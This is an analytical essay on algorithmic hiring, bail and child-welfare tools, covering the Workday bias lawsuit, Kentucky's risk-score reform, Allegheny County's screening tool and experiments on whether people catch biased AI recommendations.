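Workday sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, job applicants claim that its features for matching and ranking candidates discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the court ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026) because the company has its headquarters in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

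On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, which it says could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. The first argument would not clear the software if recruiters tend to follow its advice. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

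Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so a useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at employers with and without the features. The plaintiffs' expert could not make that comparison because the data Workday provided did not include age.

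### The case for audits

The Workday case shows why records matter even when the law sets no pass mark. Applicants who had received a notice would know that software had assessed them, and selection rates for each employer would help a court decide whether their claims belong together. New York City's audits leave out age, so they would not have settled the age claim, but the same method could cover age. A published audit with a low ratio can give a rejected applicant a reason to sue or a regulator a reason to investigate.

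Audits also help employers that buy software. A buyer can ask each vendor for results and choose a tool with smaller gaps between groups, or demand that the vendor reduce them. Even a flawed audit is useful for this if it gives the number of applicants in each group, because the buyer can then estimate how much of a gap might be due to chance. By November 2024 at least 11 auditors were offering bias audits, a market that hardly existed before the law.

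An audit's value as evidence gives employers a reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues' findings suggest that many lawyers would advise against posting bad results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to a public repository, keep old ones available and identify the version of the tool. That would make audits easier to find and compare, but employers could still claim that their tools fall outside the law. A legislature could prevent this by requiring an audit whenever software scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. California's approach complements such a requirement because an employer there cannot assume that never having tested its software will protect it in court.

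## Bail judges and child-welfare screeners: who overrides the algorithm, and for whom

Workday argues in its defence that recruiters, not its software, decide whom to reject. Laws that require human oversight are based on the similar idea that a person who can overrule a biased score can prevent the harm. Judges setting bail in Kentucky departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones with the same risk score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, child-abuse hotline workers treated Black and white families more alike than they would have if they had followed the county's algorithm.

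### Kentucky's bail reform

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial. The judge can require money bail, a deposit that the defendant must post to get out of jail. In August 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, whom police had arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, as McKay (2025) recounts in *Who decides?*

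Kentucky officials use a checklist to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The version they used from March 2011 had 12 questions and a maximum of 24 points. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added 1. Defendants with up to 5 points were rated low risk, those with 6 to 13 moderate and those with 14 or more high. An official described the case to a judge by phone, usually without the defendant present, and the judge decided within minutes.

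In June 2011 a new law made the risk level a mandatory part of these calls. It also recommended release without money bail, or "lenient bail", for everyone at low or moderate risk. About 90 per cent of cases qualified, but before the law judges had granted lenient bail in only 32 per cent. Legislators wanted to reduce the jail population, but they left the final decision to the judges, who could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

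The economists Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance with the reform would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate actually rose by four points, from 63 to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge granted lenient bail to 37 per cent of these defendants. Some judges granted it to more than 70 per cent, and others almost never did.

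In a study of more than a million criminal cases, Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with the small increase in releases, according to the abstract in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017). She found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differing trends across the state.

Other states have had results similar to Kentucky's. Virginia introduced a risk score to steer the lowest-risk non-violent offenders away from prison and jail, but the share whom judges diverted fell from 34 to 33 per cent. *Judging Risk* cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, overrode as many as 66 per cent of recommendations to release defendants.

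### The same scores with new advice

Kentucky's judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the reform added a recommendation, so researchers can separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses a period in which only the recommendation was new and the checklist stayed the same. High-risk defendants were the comparison group, because the law recommended nothing for them. Relative to that group, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31 per cent.

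This is much more than the four-point rise in releases. The samples differ, but the gap is probably also partly because many defendants had been paying their bail. Waiving bail for a defendant who could have paid it saves the defendant money but does not add to the number released.

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants who score 13 and 14 are nearly alike, but only those with 13 received the recommendation. After the law took effect, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The gap had been 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges already treated "moderate" defendants better than "high" ones and those just above the line more often had felony records. The 6.2-point increase is an estimate of the recommendation's effect.

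That estimate may be slightly too high, because officials had not always told judges the risk level before the law required it. Albright (2025) checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the advice does not. The label's effect there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. Correcting for this, Albright puts the recommendation's effect at 4.6 to 6.2 points. That is an increase of 30 to 40 per cent, since 16 per cent of defendants just above the line where the recommendation changes received lenient bail.

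### Half the benefit for Black defendants

The 2024 version of Albright's paper also includes an analysis by race that the 2025 version leaves out. The first two rows of this table cover the cases that received the recommendation, and the last two cover all defendants.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient bail before the law | 31% | 30% |
| Increase due to the recommendation | 17.5 points | 9.4 points |
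| Lenient bail if judges had always followed the risk level | 94.8% | 91.5% |
| Actual lenient bail after the law | 46.0% | 36.7% |

Before the law took effect, judges had treated Black and white defendants almost equally. If they had then granted lenient bail to everyone at low or moderate risk and to nobody else, white defendants would have had a 3.3-point advantage because their risk scores were lower on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Albright found that white defendants were more likely to receive lenient bail than Black defendants with identical scores, a difference that had not existed before the recommendation was introduced.

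The obvious explanation is that individual judges gave white defendants the benefit of the doubt. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that, in a 2019 study of Kentucky, judges treated a "moderate" label as low risk for white defendants, while for Black defendants "it was interpreted as a signal of higher risk".

Albright's later analysis suggests that the racial difference comes mainly from differences between judges. When the analysis allows each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrinks by 75 per cent and is no longer statistically significant. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants changed their behaviour less, whatever the defendant's race. If a judge's share was 10 points higher, the response was about 4 points weaker.

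A racial gap can arise even if every judge is even-handed. If judges in mostly white counties become more lenient towards everyone and judges elsewhere hardly change, white defendants gain more across the state. Pooled hiring data can similarly show a gap that doesn't exist at any single employer.

This also reconciles Albright's result with Stevenson's. The gap widened statewide, but Stevenson found no remaining change once she allowed each circuit court its own trend. An auditor who checked judges one at a time for racial bias would have found little, and training each judge to treat Black and white defendants alike would have left most of the new gap.

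### A recommendation as cover

Albright's theory is that judges responded to advice based on a risk level they already knew because the advice protected them from blame. The mistake is public when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Kentucky's judges are elected, so they have reason to avoid the public mistake. After the reform, a judge could blame the legislature if someone they released committed a crime.

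In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail if

P(misconduct) × cost of blame > P(detention) × cost of detention

The judge bears the losses from both lenient bail and money bail. Suppose a defendant has a 10 per cent chance of misconduct if released on lenient bail, for which the judge would suffer 10 units of blame. Money bail has a 40 per cent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which would be a loss of 2 units to the judge. The expected loss is 1.0 for lenient bail and 0.8 for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation cuts the blame from 10 units to 7, the expected loss from lenient bail falls to 0.7 and the judge grants it, although the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

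The best evidence that advice influences judges apart from the information it gives them comes from people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a checklist that these people were low risk, yet lenient bail for them rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. This does not prove that blame was the reason, because the recommendation was part of a statute and some judges may have thought they ought to follow the legislature's wishes.

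If the theory is right, judges may have less cover for lenient bail where voters are more suspicious of it. Albright suggests that this happens in racially mixed places, which would explain why judges there responded less. The evidence is thin, because the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants loses statistical significance after controlling for whether the county is rural.

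The theory also predicts that a harsh recommendation will make people harsher, because overruling it exposes them to more blame. Albright quotes a school therapist who described this worry about software that predicts self-harm: "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk". A reviewer with this worry may approve a flag even after seeing that it is wrong.

### Are overrides any good?

Kentucky's results show how often judges overrode the advice, but not whether they were right to. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant may know something that the checklist leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk score. The study counted missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct, the outcomes judges were legally required to predict.

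A fair comparison has to separate skill from strictness. A judge who detains nearly everyone will have little misconduct among the people she releases, whatever her skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 70 per cent of defendants, the algorithmic alternative is to release the 70 per cent with the lowest scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge received a similar mix of people, and the researchers used this to estimate the missing outcomes. In an invented example, one judge releases 80 per cent of the defendants below a certain score, and 12 per cent of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90 per cent, and 13.5 per cent of those commit misconduct. Extending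 this trend to a judge who releases all of them gives 15 per cent, which is the estimate for the algorithm. If a judge with the same overall release rate as the algorithm has a misconduct rate of 17 per cent, her overrides have raised it by two percentage points.

On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by overriding it at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

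The method depends on extending the line correctly beyond the judges in the data. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended it in several different ways and when they used narrower definitions of misconduct. Their measure of misconduct still includes arrests, which can reflect unequal policing, as they did with COMPAS. They also compare judges with an algorithm that decides alone, so the comparison does not show that judges would have done better without an algorithm.

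### What the best judges did differently

A court could not have identified the best 10 per cent of judges from their CVs. They were similar to the others in age, background, political affiliation and years on the bench, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about as often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

The gap between the better and weaker judges seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to aggravating factors that predict more. The weaker judges also relied more on money bail, while the better ones more often ordered treatment for addiction or counselling for mental illness.

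Weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, which did not improve their record. Albright points out that judges who fear public blame would be expected to react the same way, so the reaction need not be a mistake about risk.

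In a survey, the weaker judges said they placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones emphasised mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. The researchers suggest teaching judges to consider these three factors, and restricting the discretion of those who do not improve.

Identifying those judges would take a lot of data. If a judge releases 500 people and 16 per cent commit misconduct, chance makes that rate uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, which is more than the average harm from overrides. Reducing the uncertainty to 1 point would take around 5,000 releases. A city with many cases and random assignment could do this over several years, but a small agency with a handful of reviewers could not.

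### Allegheny County's hotline

Child-welfare workers also combine a risk score with their own judgement, and the evidence about them is more encouraging. Allegheny County's hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Workers "screen in" the calls they think the county should investigate. Unnecessary investigations put families under strain, but a child can die if a worker misses a real danger.

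In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families from 1 to 20. It uses public records, including welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health data, to predict whether the authorities will place a child outside the home and whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the case. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

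Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child rated high-risk and nobody else. The first three rows of this table come from their *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The last row uses their counts of children labelled "mandatory".

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
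|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, all high-risk children | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" children only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The gap was 10.8 points smaller with workers in charge than with the tool alone. The tool's higher overall investigation rate does not seem to explain this difference. The tool would have investigated about 59 per cent of these Black and white children, against the workers' 47 per cent, but the last row shows that the gap is still 11.7 points when the tool selects only 27 per cent. Angelova and colleagues ruled out this kind of explanation by holding the release rate fixed.

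But the table also shows that the gap in workers' decisions was nearly the same with the tool as before it was introduced. Workers kept the algorithm from widening the gap but did little to narrow it.

### The county's objection

These figures correct those in the original study, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2022. After seeing that study, county employees told the researchers that its data had faulty identifiers for some children and that the county used different rules for excluding cases. The county supplied new data, and the number of children in the analysis fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

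The main result hardly changed from the first version, which put the gap at 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for workers. But the accuracy comparison reversed. In the first version, the tool alone was right 51.0 per cent of the time and workers 46.5 per cent, whereas workers were ahead in the new data, by 50.4 per cent to 48.4. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

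The researchers also doubt that accuracy means much here, because a decision to investigate can lead to a child's removal, which is the outcome the tool predicts, and workers were not trying to predict that outcome anyway. The screening records cannot show whether the smaller racial gap was justified. If the Black children reported were in more danger on average, a smaller gap could mean that workers left some of them unprotected. If unequal reporting and past removals had inflated these children's scores, workers were right to discount the scores.

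### When the tool was wrong

A software fault allowed a more direct test of oversight. For some time after the launch, the tool wrongly read certain facts in families' records as zero. As a result, workers saw scores that were too high or too low, though most were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later compared the scores workers saw with the correct scores.

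Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They could do this because they had heard the call and could check the same records. If the tool counted a parent's criminal history as zero, for instance, a worker could open the file and see that history. The researchers credit the county with being unusually open about the fault.

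They also found that workers' decisions changed markedly after the tool's introduction, so workers had not ignored it. Racial and economic disparities did not change significantly, which fits the small difference between the first two rows of the table. Wrong scores influenced workers less than correct ones, but this does not show that workers caught every wrong score.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a later field experiment that compared child-protection decisions made with and without access to a risk score. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. The paper's explanation is that a low score gave workers a benchmark to use in place of a stereotype about the family. In that trial the algorithm seems to have corrected the workers' judgments, whereas in Allegheny County the workers limited the algorithm's effect. The workers in the trial also wanted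 to treat families more equally, and the paper cautions that places with different families, beliefs or training may not see the same benefit.

### What might explain the difference?

Angelova and colleagues measured accuracy, while the clearest result from Allegheny County is about disparity, so the studies do not show that hotline workers have better judgement than judges. Still, several differences between the two jobs could affect who benefits from an override.

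Whether human review corrects an algorithm's error depends partly on whether the reviewer can check it. A child-welfare worker can look up an entry missing from a family's file, but a judge cannot look up whether a correctly calculated score will turn out to be wrong about a defendant, because the outcome lies in the future. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosis, and distrust of algorithms in tasks that involve predicting the future. Nearly all the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had private information, but most used it badly, so access to such information is not enough.

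Time pressure may also matter, though it cannot be the main reason. Kentucky's judges had a few minutes and a summary over the phone, so they had little chance to find evidence that a risk level was wrong. But time pressure usually makes people rely on a machine more, and these judges mostly disregarded its advice.

Incentives explain more of their behaviour. Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a reform that included a risk score. New Jersey's governors appoint its judges, and two successive governors supported the reform. Hotline workers also face blame if they leave a child in danger, which should push them towards investigating. But the county cannot investigate every call, so they are also under pressure to screen some out.

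Judges and screeners both get poor feedback on their decisions. A judge hears about released defendants who are arrested again, but never learns which detained defendants would not have been. The weaker judges' reaction to a single violent case suggests that this one-sided feedback can make decisions worse. Reviewers would find regular figures on how their own overrides turned out, broken down by group, more useful than occasional reports of bad outcomes.

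Whether human overrides widen or narrow racial gaps may depend mostly on what the tool recommends. Kentucky's checklist recommended lenient bail for more than 90 per cent of both Black and white defendants, so judges could hardly narrow the gap but could widen it considerably. In Allegheny County the tool alone would have produced a gap of 17.9 percentage points, which almost any inconsistency in following it would reduce. If workers had followed its high-risk label for half the children and tossed a coin for the rest, they would have investigated 59 per cent of Black children and 50 per cent of white children, halving the gap without knowing which scores were wrong.

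The rules can also make overrides easier in one direction than the other. Allegheny's workers need a supervisor's approval to drop a "mandatory" case but not to investigate a low-scoring one. The "mandatory" label applies to 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children, so workers need approval more often when they want to spare a Black family an investigation.

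## Two experiments with recruiters and lenders: whether people catch a biased recommendation

Court and hotline records show what judges and screeners did with the advice they received, but not what they would have done with fairer or more biased advice. Two large experiments on hiring and lending tested this by varying the advice. In one, people mostly disregarded the software, and in the other they followed it up to nine times out of ten. In both, biased advice changed which groups people chose.

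### Sums, loans and two kinds of AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the experiment in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They wanted participants to choose between real people whose performance was known, so in February 2023 they had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The same people also decided how much they would repay on a 100-point loan after investing it and turning it into 300 points. On average they got 61 sums right and offered to repay 108 points.

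The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at each task. A "generic" AI used gender, nationality, age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" AI used the same inputs except gender and nationality. The team had first tried reweighting the training data, as Amsterdam did, but could not get satisfactory results for both gender and nationality at once.

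Dropping the two inputs reduced accuracy from 0.917 to 0.845 in lending and from 0.913 to 0.845 in hiring, so the share of wrong predictions nearly doubled. All four figures may be too high, because the researchers did not set aside a separate group of people for testing. The fair AI was fair only in a narrow sense, because it still used age, and income could act as a proxy for gender.

That summer, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Before choosing, they all stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Participants with an AI saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned those with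 the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also paid each participant according to how well one of the applicants that participant chose had performed.

### Weak reliance, changed choices

Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

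They would have done better to follow either. This table compares the average performance of the applicants they chose with that of the applicants the AI recommended:

| | Chosen without AI | Chosen with fair AI | Chosen with generic AI | Recommended by fair AI | Recommended by generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sums (hiring) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Points repaid (lending) | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 | 114.9 | 119.8 |

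Without AI, the professionals chose no better than chance, and AI hardly helped. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the main problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Algorithm aversion means disregarding a machine's advice when following it would lead to better decisions.

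The advice still affected whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men, mainly among male participants. Participants without AI also favoured Germans over Italians. The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce German participants' existing bias.

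Advice that people mostly ignore can still reverse their preference if the preference is small and the advice usually favours the other side. Suppose lenders see 1,000 pairs, each made up of a man and a woman, and would choose the woman in 520 of them without help. The AI recommends the man in 800 pairs. If the lenders follow it in one pair out of ten and otherwise choose as before, they pick the woman in 468 of the 900 pairs they decide for themselves and in 20 of the other 100. That makes 488, so they now favour men, although they agree with the AI only about 54 per cent of the time.

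### Did people follow the AI when it suited them?

Participants who had stated a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often, whichever AI they had. Most had stated some such preference, since only 17 per cent rated gender irrelevant and only 10 per cent rated nationality irrelevant.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. This does not show that they followed it because of the shared preference, which would be selective adherence, since someone who prefers male applicants will often agree with an AI that favours men even without looking at its advice. A better test is whether the advice changes the choices of like-minded people more than those of others. The generic AI changed people's choices by roughly the same amount whatever preference they had stated. There was some sign of selective adherence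 by gender, however, as the AI that favoured men had more effect on men than on women.

The researchers also tested whether a fair AI might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. For example, an employer might hire a woman only if she is at least two points better than the man. If her true quality is 7 and his is 6, an accurate AI reports both figures, and the employer hires the man. Without the AI, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman by mistake. The experiment found no such effect, as preferences influenced choices about equally with and without an AI.

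Participants had little insight into what they were doing. Those who used the generic AI rated it as fair as others rated the fair AI, even though the researchers had told them that the generic AI used gender and nationality. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed its recommendations than other participants. An employer therefore can't just ask its reviewers to find out whether they are checking the software's advice.

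In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, several put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. An overseer who works for the company that benefits from a bias may therefore let it stand, even after noticing it. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

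### Following biased advice nine times out of ten

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people relied much more on the recommendations. Their 528 participants were American online workers, most of whom had little or no experience of hiring. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The other four had work histories that a separate group of people had rated as similar in quality. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships of student or ethnic associations indicated their race.

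Participants first chose without AI, then with simulated recommendations that were even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias copied the rates at which real language models had favoured white candidates, or reversed them. The severe bias recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs and only non-white ones for low-status jobs, or the opposite. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates, and how often participants did:

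| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, as in real models | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, matching stereotypes | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
| Severe, against stereotypes | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

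The analysis covers 1,526 scenarios. Without AI or with even-handed advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at statistically similar rates. With moderately biased advice, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. With severely biased advice, they departed from the AI's recommendations in only 9 to 15 per cent of cases.

People with a low opinion of the AI were still influenced by it. Among those who called the recommendations poor, advice severely biased towards non-white candidates for high-status jobs still reduced the probability of favouring white candidates by about 45 percentage points. Among those who said the recommendations had not been important to them, severe bias that matched stereotypes changed choices by only 4 points on average, but severe bias against stereotypes changed them by 49 points. People may be better at noticing the kind of bias they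 have heard about.

### Why the results differ

Wilson and colleagues' participants seem to show automation bias, since they followed the advice whichever group it favoured. But the four main candidates in each scenario were about equally qualified, so participants could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate. In the Commission's experiment, by contrast, applicants differed in age, education, income and other respects, and participants had just written down which of these they cared about, so they had their own reasons to disagree with the AI.

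The experiment in *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) also supports this explanation. Participants chose between two candidates with similar overall scores and followed gender-biased advice about 70 per cent of the time, even though they were under less time pressure than Wilson and colleagues' participants and could compare the candidates on four simple ratings. Such close choices are also common in real hiring. When hundreds of people apply for ten interviews, many of those near the cut-off are hard to tell apart, and biased advice can do the most damage in choosing between them.

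The form of the advice probably mattered too. Wilson and colleagues simply marked some candidates as recommended, which saved effort for participants who had four minutes to read five résumés. The Commission's experiment described each applicant in a table of six facts. A participant could read it quickly, see which facts had raised or lowered the grade, and disagree with any of them.

Payment is a less convincing explanation. Wilson and colleagues paid a flat $8.65, while the Commission's researchers rewarded good choices. That reward gave people a reason to think harder, but it also gave them a reason to follow the AI, and they did not act on that second reason. The stakes were small, since choosing the applicants recommended by the generic AI would have earned a recruiter less than one euro more on average. Participants also got no feedback during the task that could have shown them the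 AI was better than they were.

The warning cannot explain much of the difference either. Wilson and colleagues did not tell participants that the advice might be biased. The Commission's researchers did, but their participants followed the fair AI, which had a reassuring description, just as rarely as the biased one. The professionals may have trusted their own judgement more than the online workers did. Neither experiment varied all these conditions separately, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

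Reviewers may also rely only modestly on a recommendation when they can check the facts, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County could. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked the paperwork for court rulings against debtors. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people using it tended to do slightly worse than those who reviewed the same cases without it.

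### Explanations, warnings and training

Explanations are a popular remedy because they should help a reviewer spot a bad recommendation. Kuhl and Bush tested this with 294 participants, who each made 20 choices alone, then 20 with an AI, then 20 more alone. Whenever the AI compared a man with a woman, it recommended whichever gender the researchers had set it to favour. Half of the groups were also shown a change that would supposedly have reversed the recommendation, such as more education for the losing candidate.

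These explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the AI, but they did affect the choices people later made on their own. People who had received no explanations carried over the AI's bias, while those who had received explanations shifted towards the other gender. The result comes from 130 participants, whose choices between candidates with exactly equal scores could be compared before and after. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have provoked a reaction against the AI, which would replace one bias with another rather than correct it.

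The explanations were also misleading. Each recommendation was based on gender, but a rejected candidate nearly always scored lower in some respect that an explanation could cite instead. The display in the Commission's experiment showed the bias openly, with plus signs for men and minus signs for women, yet the generic AI still influenced choices. An explanation can help only if it gives the real reason and the reviewer is willing to reject that reason.

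In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to select applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. People checked the system's output more thoroughly when told that it could make mistakes, but not when reminded that they were responsible for the decision. Those who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. This suggests that employers should tell reviewers how the software goes wrong, not just have them sign a statement accepting responsibility. But checking whether an applicant has a degree will not reveal that the software is biased toward men.

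Wilson and colleagues gave some participants an implicit association test before they read any résumés and gave it to the rest afterwards. The results are relevant to training because many employers use the test in courses on unconscious bias. It measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories, in this case race and social status. Being faster when "white" shares a key with "high status" counts as a sign that someone associates the two.

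Taking the test first changed the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by about 13 per cent. People chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs and Asian candidates less often for low-status ones. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so it may have worked just by making them think about race. Wilson and colleagues did not find that the test significantly changed how closely people followed the AI. People took the test minutes before the task, whereas a yearly training course may have no such effect by the time a recruiter reads the next application.

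EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, recommends training, guidance on when to override the AI and continuous monitoring of results. It also suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These ideas are sensible, but the experiment tested none of them.

### What artificial tasks cannot show

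Experiments like these can show that advice changes choices, because the researchers control the advice. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens at work. Adding up numbers for five minutes is very different from a career, and nobody in the Commission's experiment had to work with the person they hired. Asking participants to state their preferences just before choosing may also have made them stick to those preferences. The professionals interviewed found the set-up relevant to their jobs but objected to the characteristics provided, and one said a résumé was needed.

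Wilson and colleagues' participants had even less at stake. They chose the unqualified candidate in 15 per cent of the original scenarios, and the researchers discarded those answers. A recruiter who might have to explain a bad choice to a manager would presumably read more carefully, though perhaps not with 300 applications to get through.

Evidence from real recruiters is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The recruiters could choose whether to look at an AI's list of recommended candidates before searching the database themselves. Their own searches produced lists that were fairer to women and men than the AI's recommendations. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more people.

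This does not prove that using the AI made them fairer. Recruiters decided for each job whether to look at its suggestions, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the jobs where they looked may have differed from the others. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so the recruiters could not deliberately favour men or women, whereas both of the large experiments showed people the protected trait. If hiding it partly explains the good result, other employers could copy that more easily than they could retrain their staff. As in Amsterdam, somebody would still need the hidden data to check the results by group.

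### Why one file cannot reveal a gap

Even better reviewers could not detect this kind of bias by studying a single case, however closely. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs and are equally well qualified. The software recommends 500 of the men and 400 of the women for interview. A reviewer opens the file of a woman it has rejected. She looks like a reasonable candidate, but so do the 500 rejected men. The software rejected 600 women, 100 more than if it had recommended women at the same rate as men, and nothing in her file shows whether she is one of the extra 100.

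Reviewers could overrule the software whenever a rejected candidate looked good enough. But if they approved one in ten rejected candidates of each sex, they would add 50 men and 60 women, and the gap would shrink only from 100 people to 90. To close it, they would have to approve 100 more rejected women than rejected men. They would have no reason to do that unless someone had told them about the gap, and approving people because of their sex could be unlawful.

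Reviewers can miss a bias even after seeing dozens of applications. If 25 reviewers share the applications equally, each sees 40 men and 40 women, and the software recommends an average of 20 of the men and 16 of the women. By chance, about one reviewer in five would see at least as many women recommended as men. Across all 2,000 applications, the software would recommend 100 more men than women, a gap far too large to put down to chance.

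People also fail to notice patterns in the recommendations they see. In Kuhl and Bush's experiment, the AI chose the same gender in all 14 of the mixed pairs it judged for each participant. If it had been equally likely to choose either, the probability of it choosing a given gender every time would have been one in 16,384. Only 8 of the 294 participants reported any systematic bias. The others were judging pairs of candidates rather than tallying the AI's choices, and recruiters working through applications do much the same.

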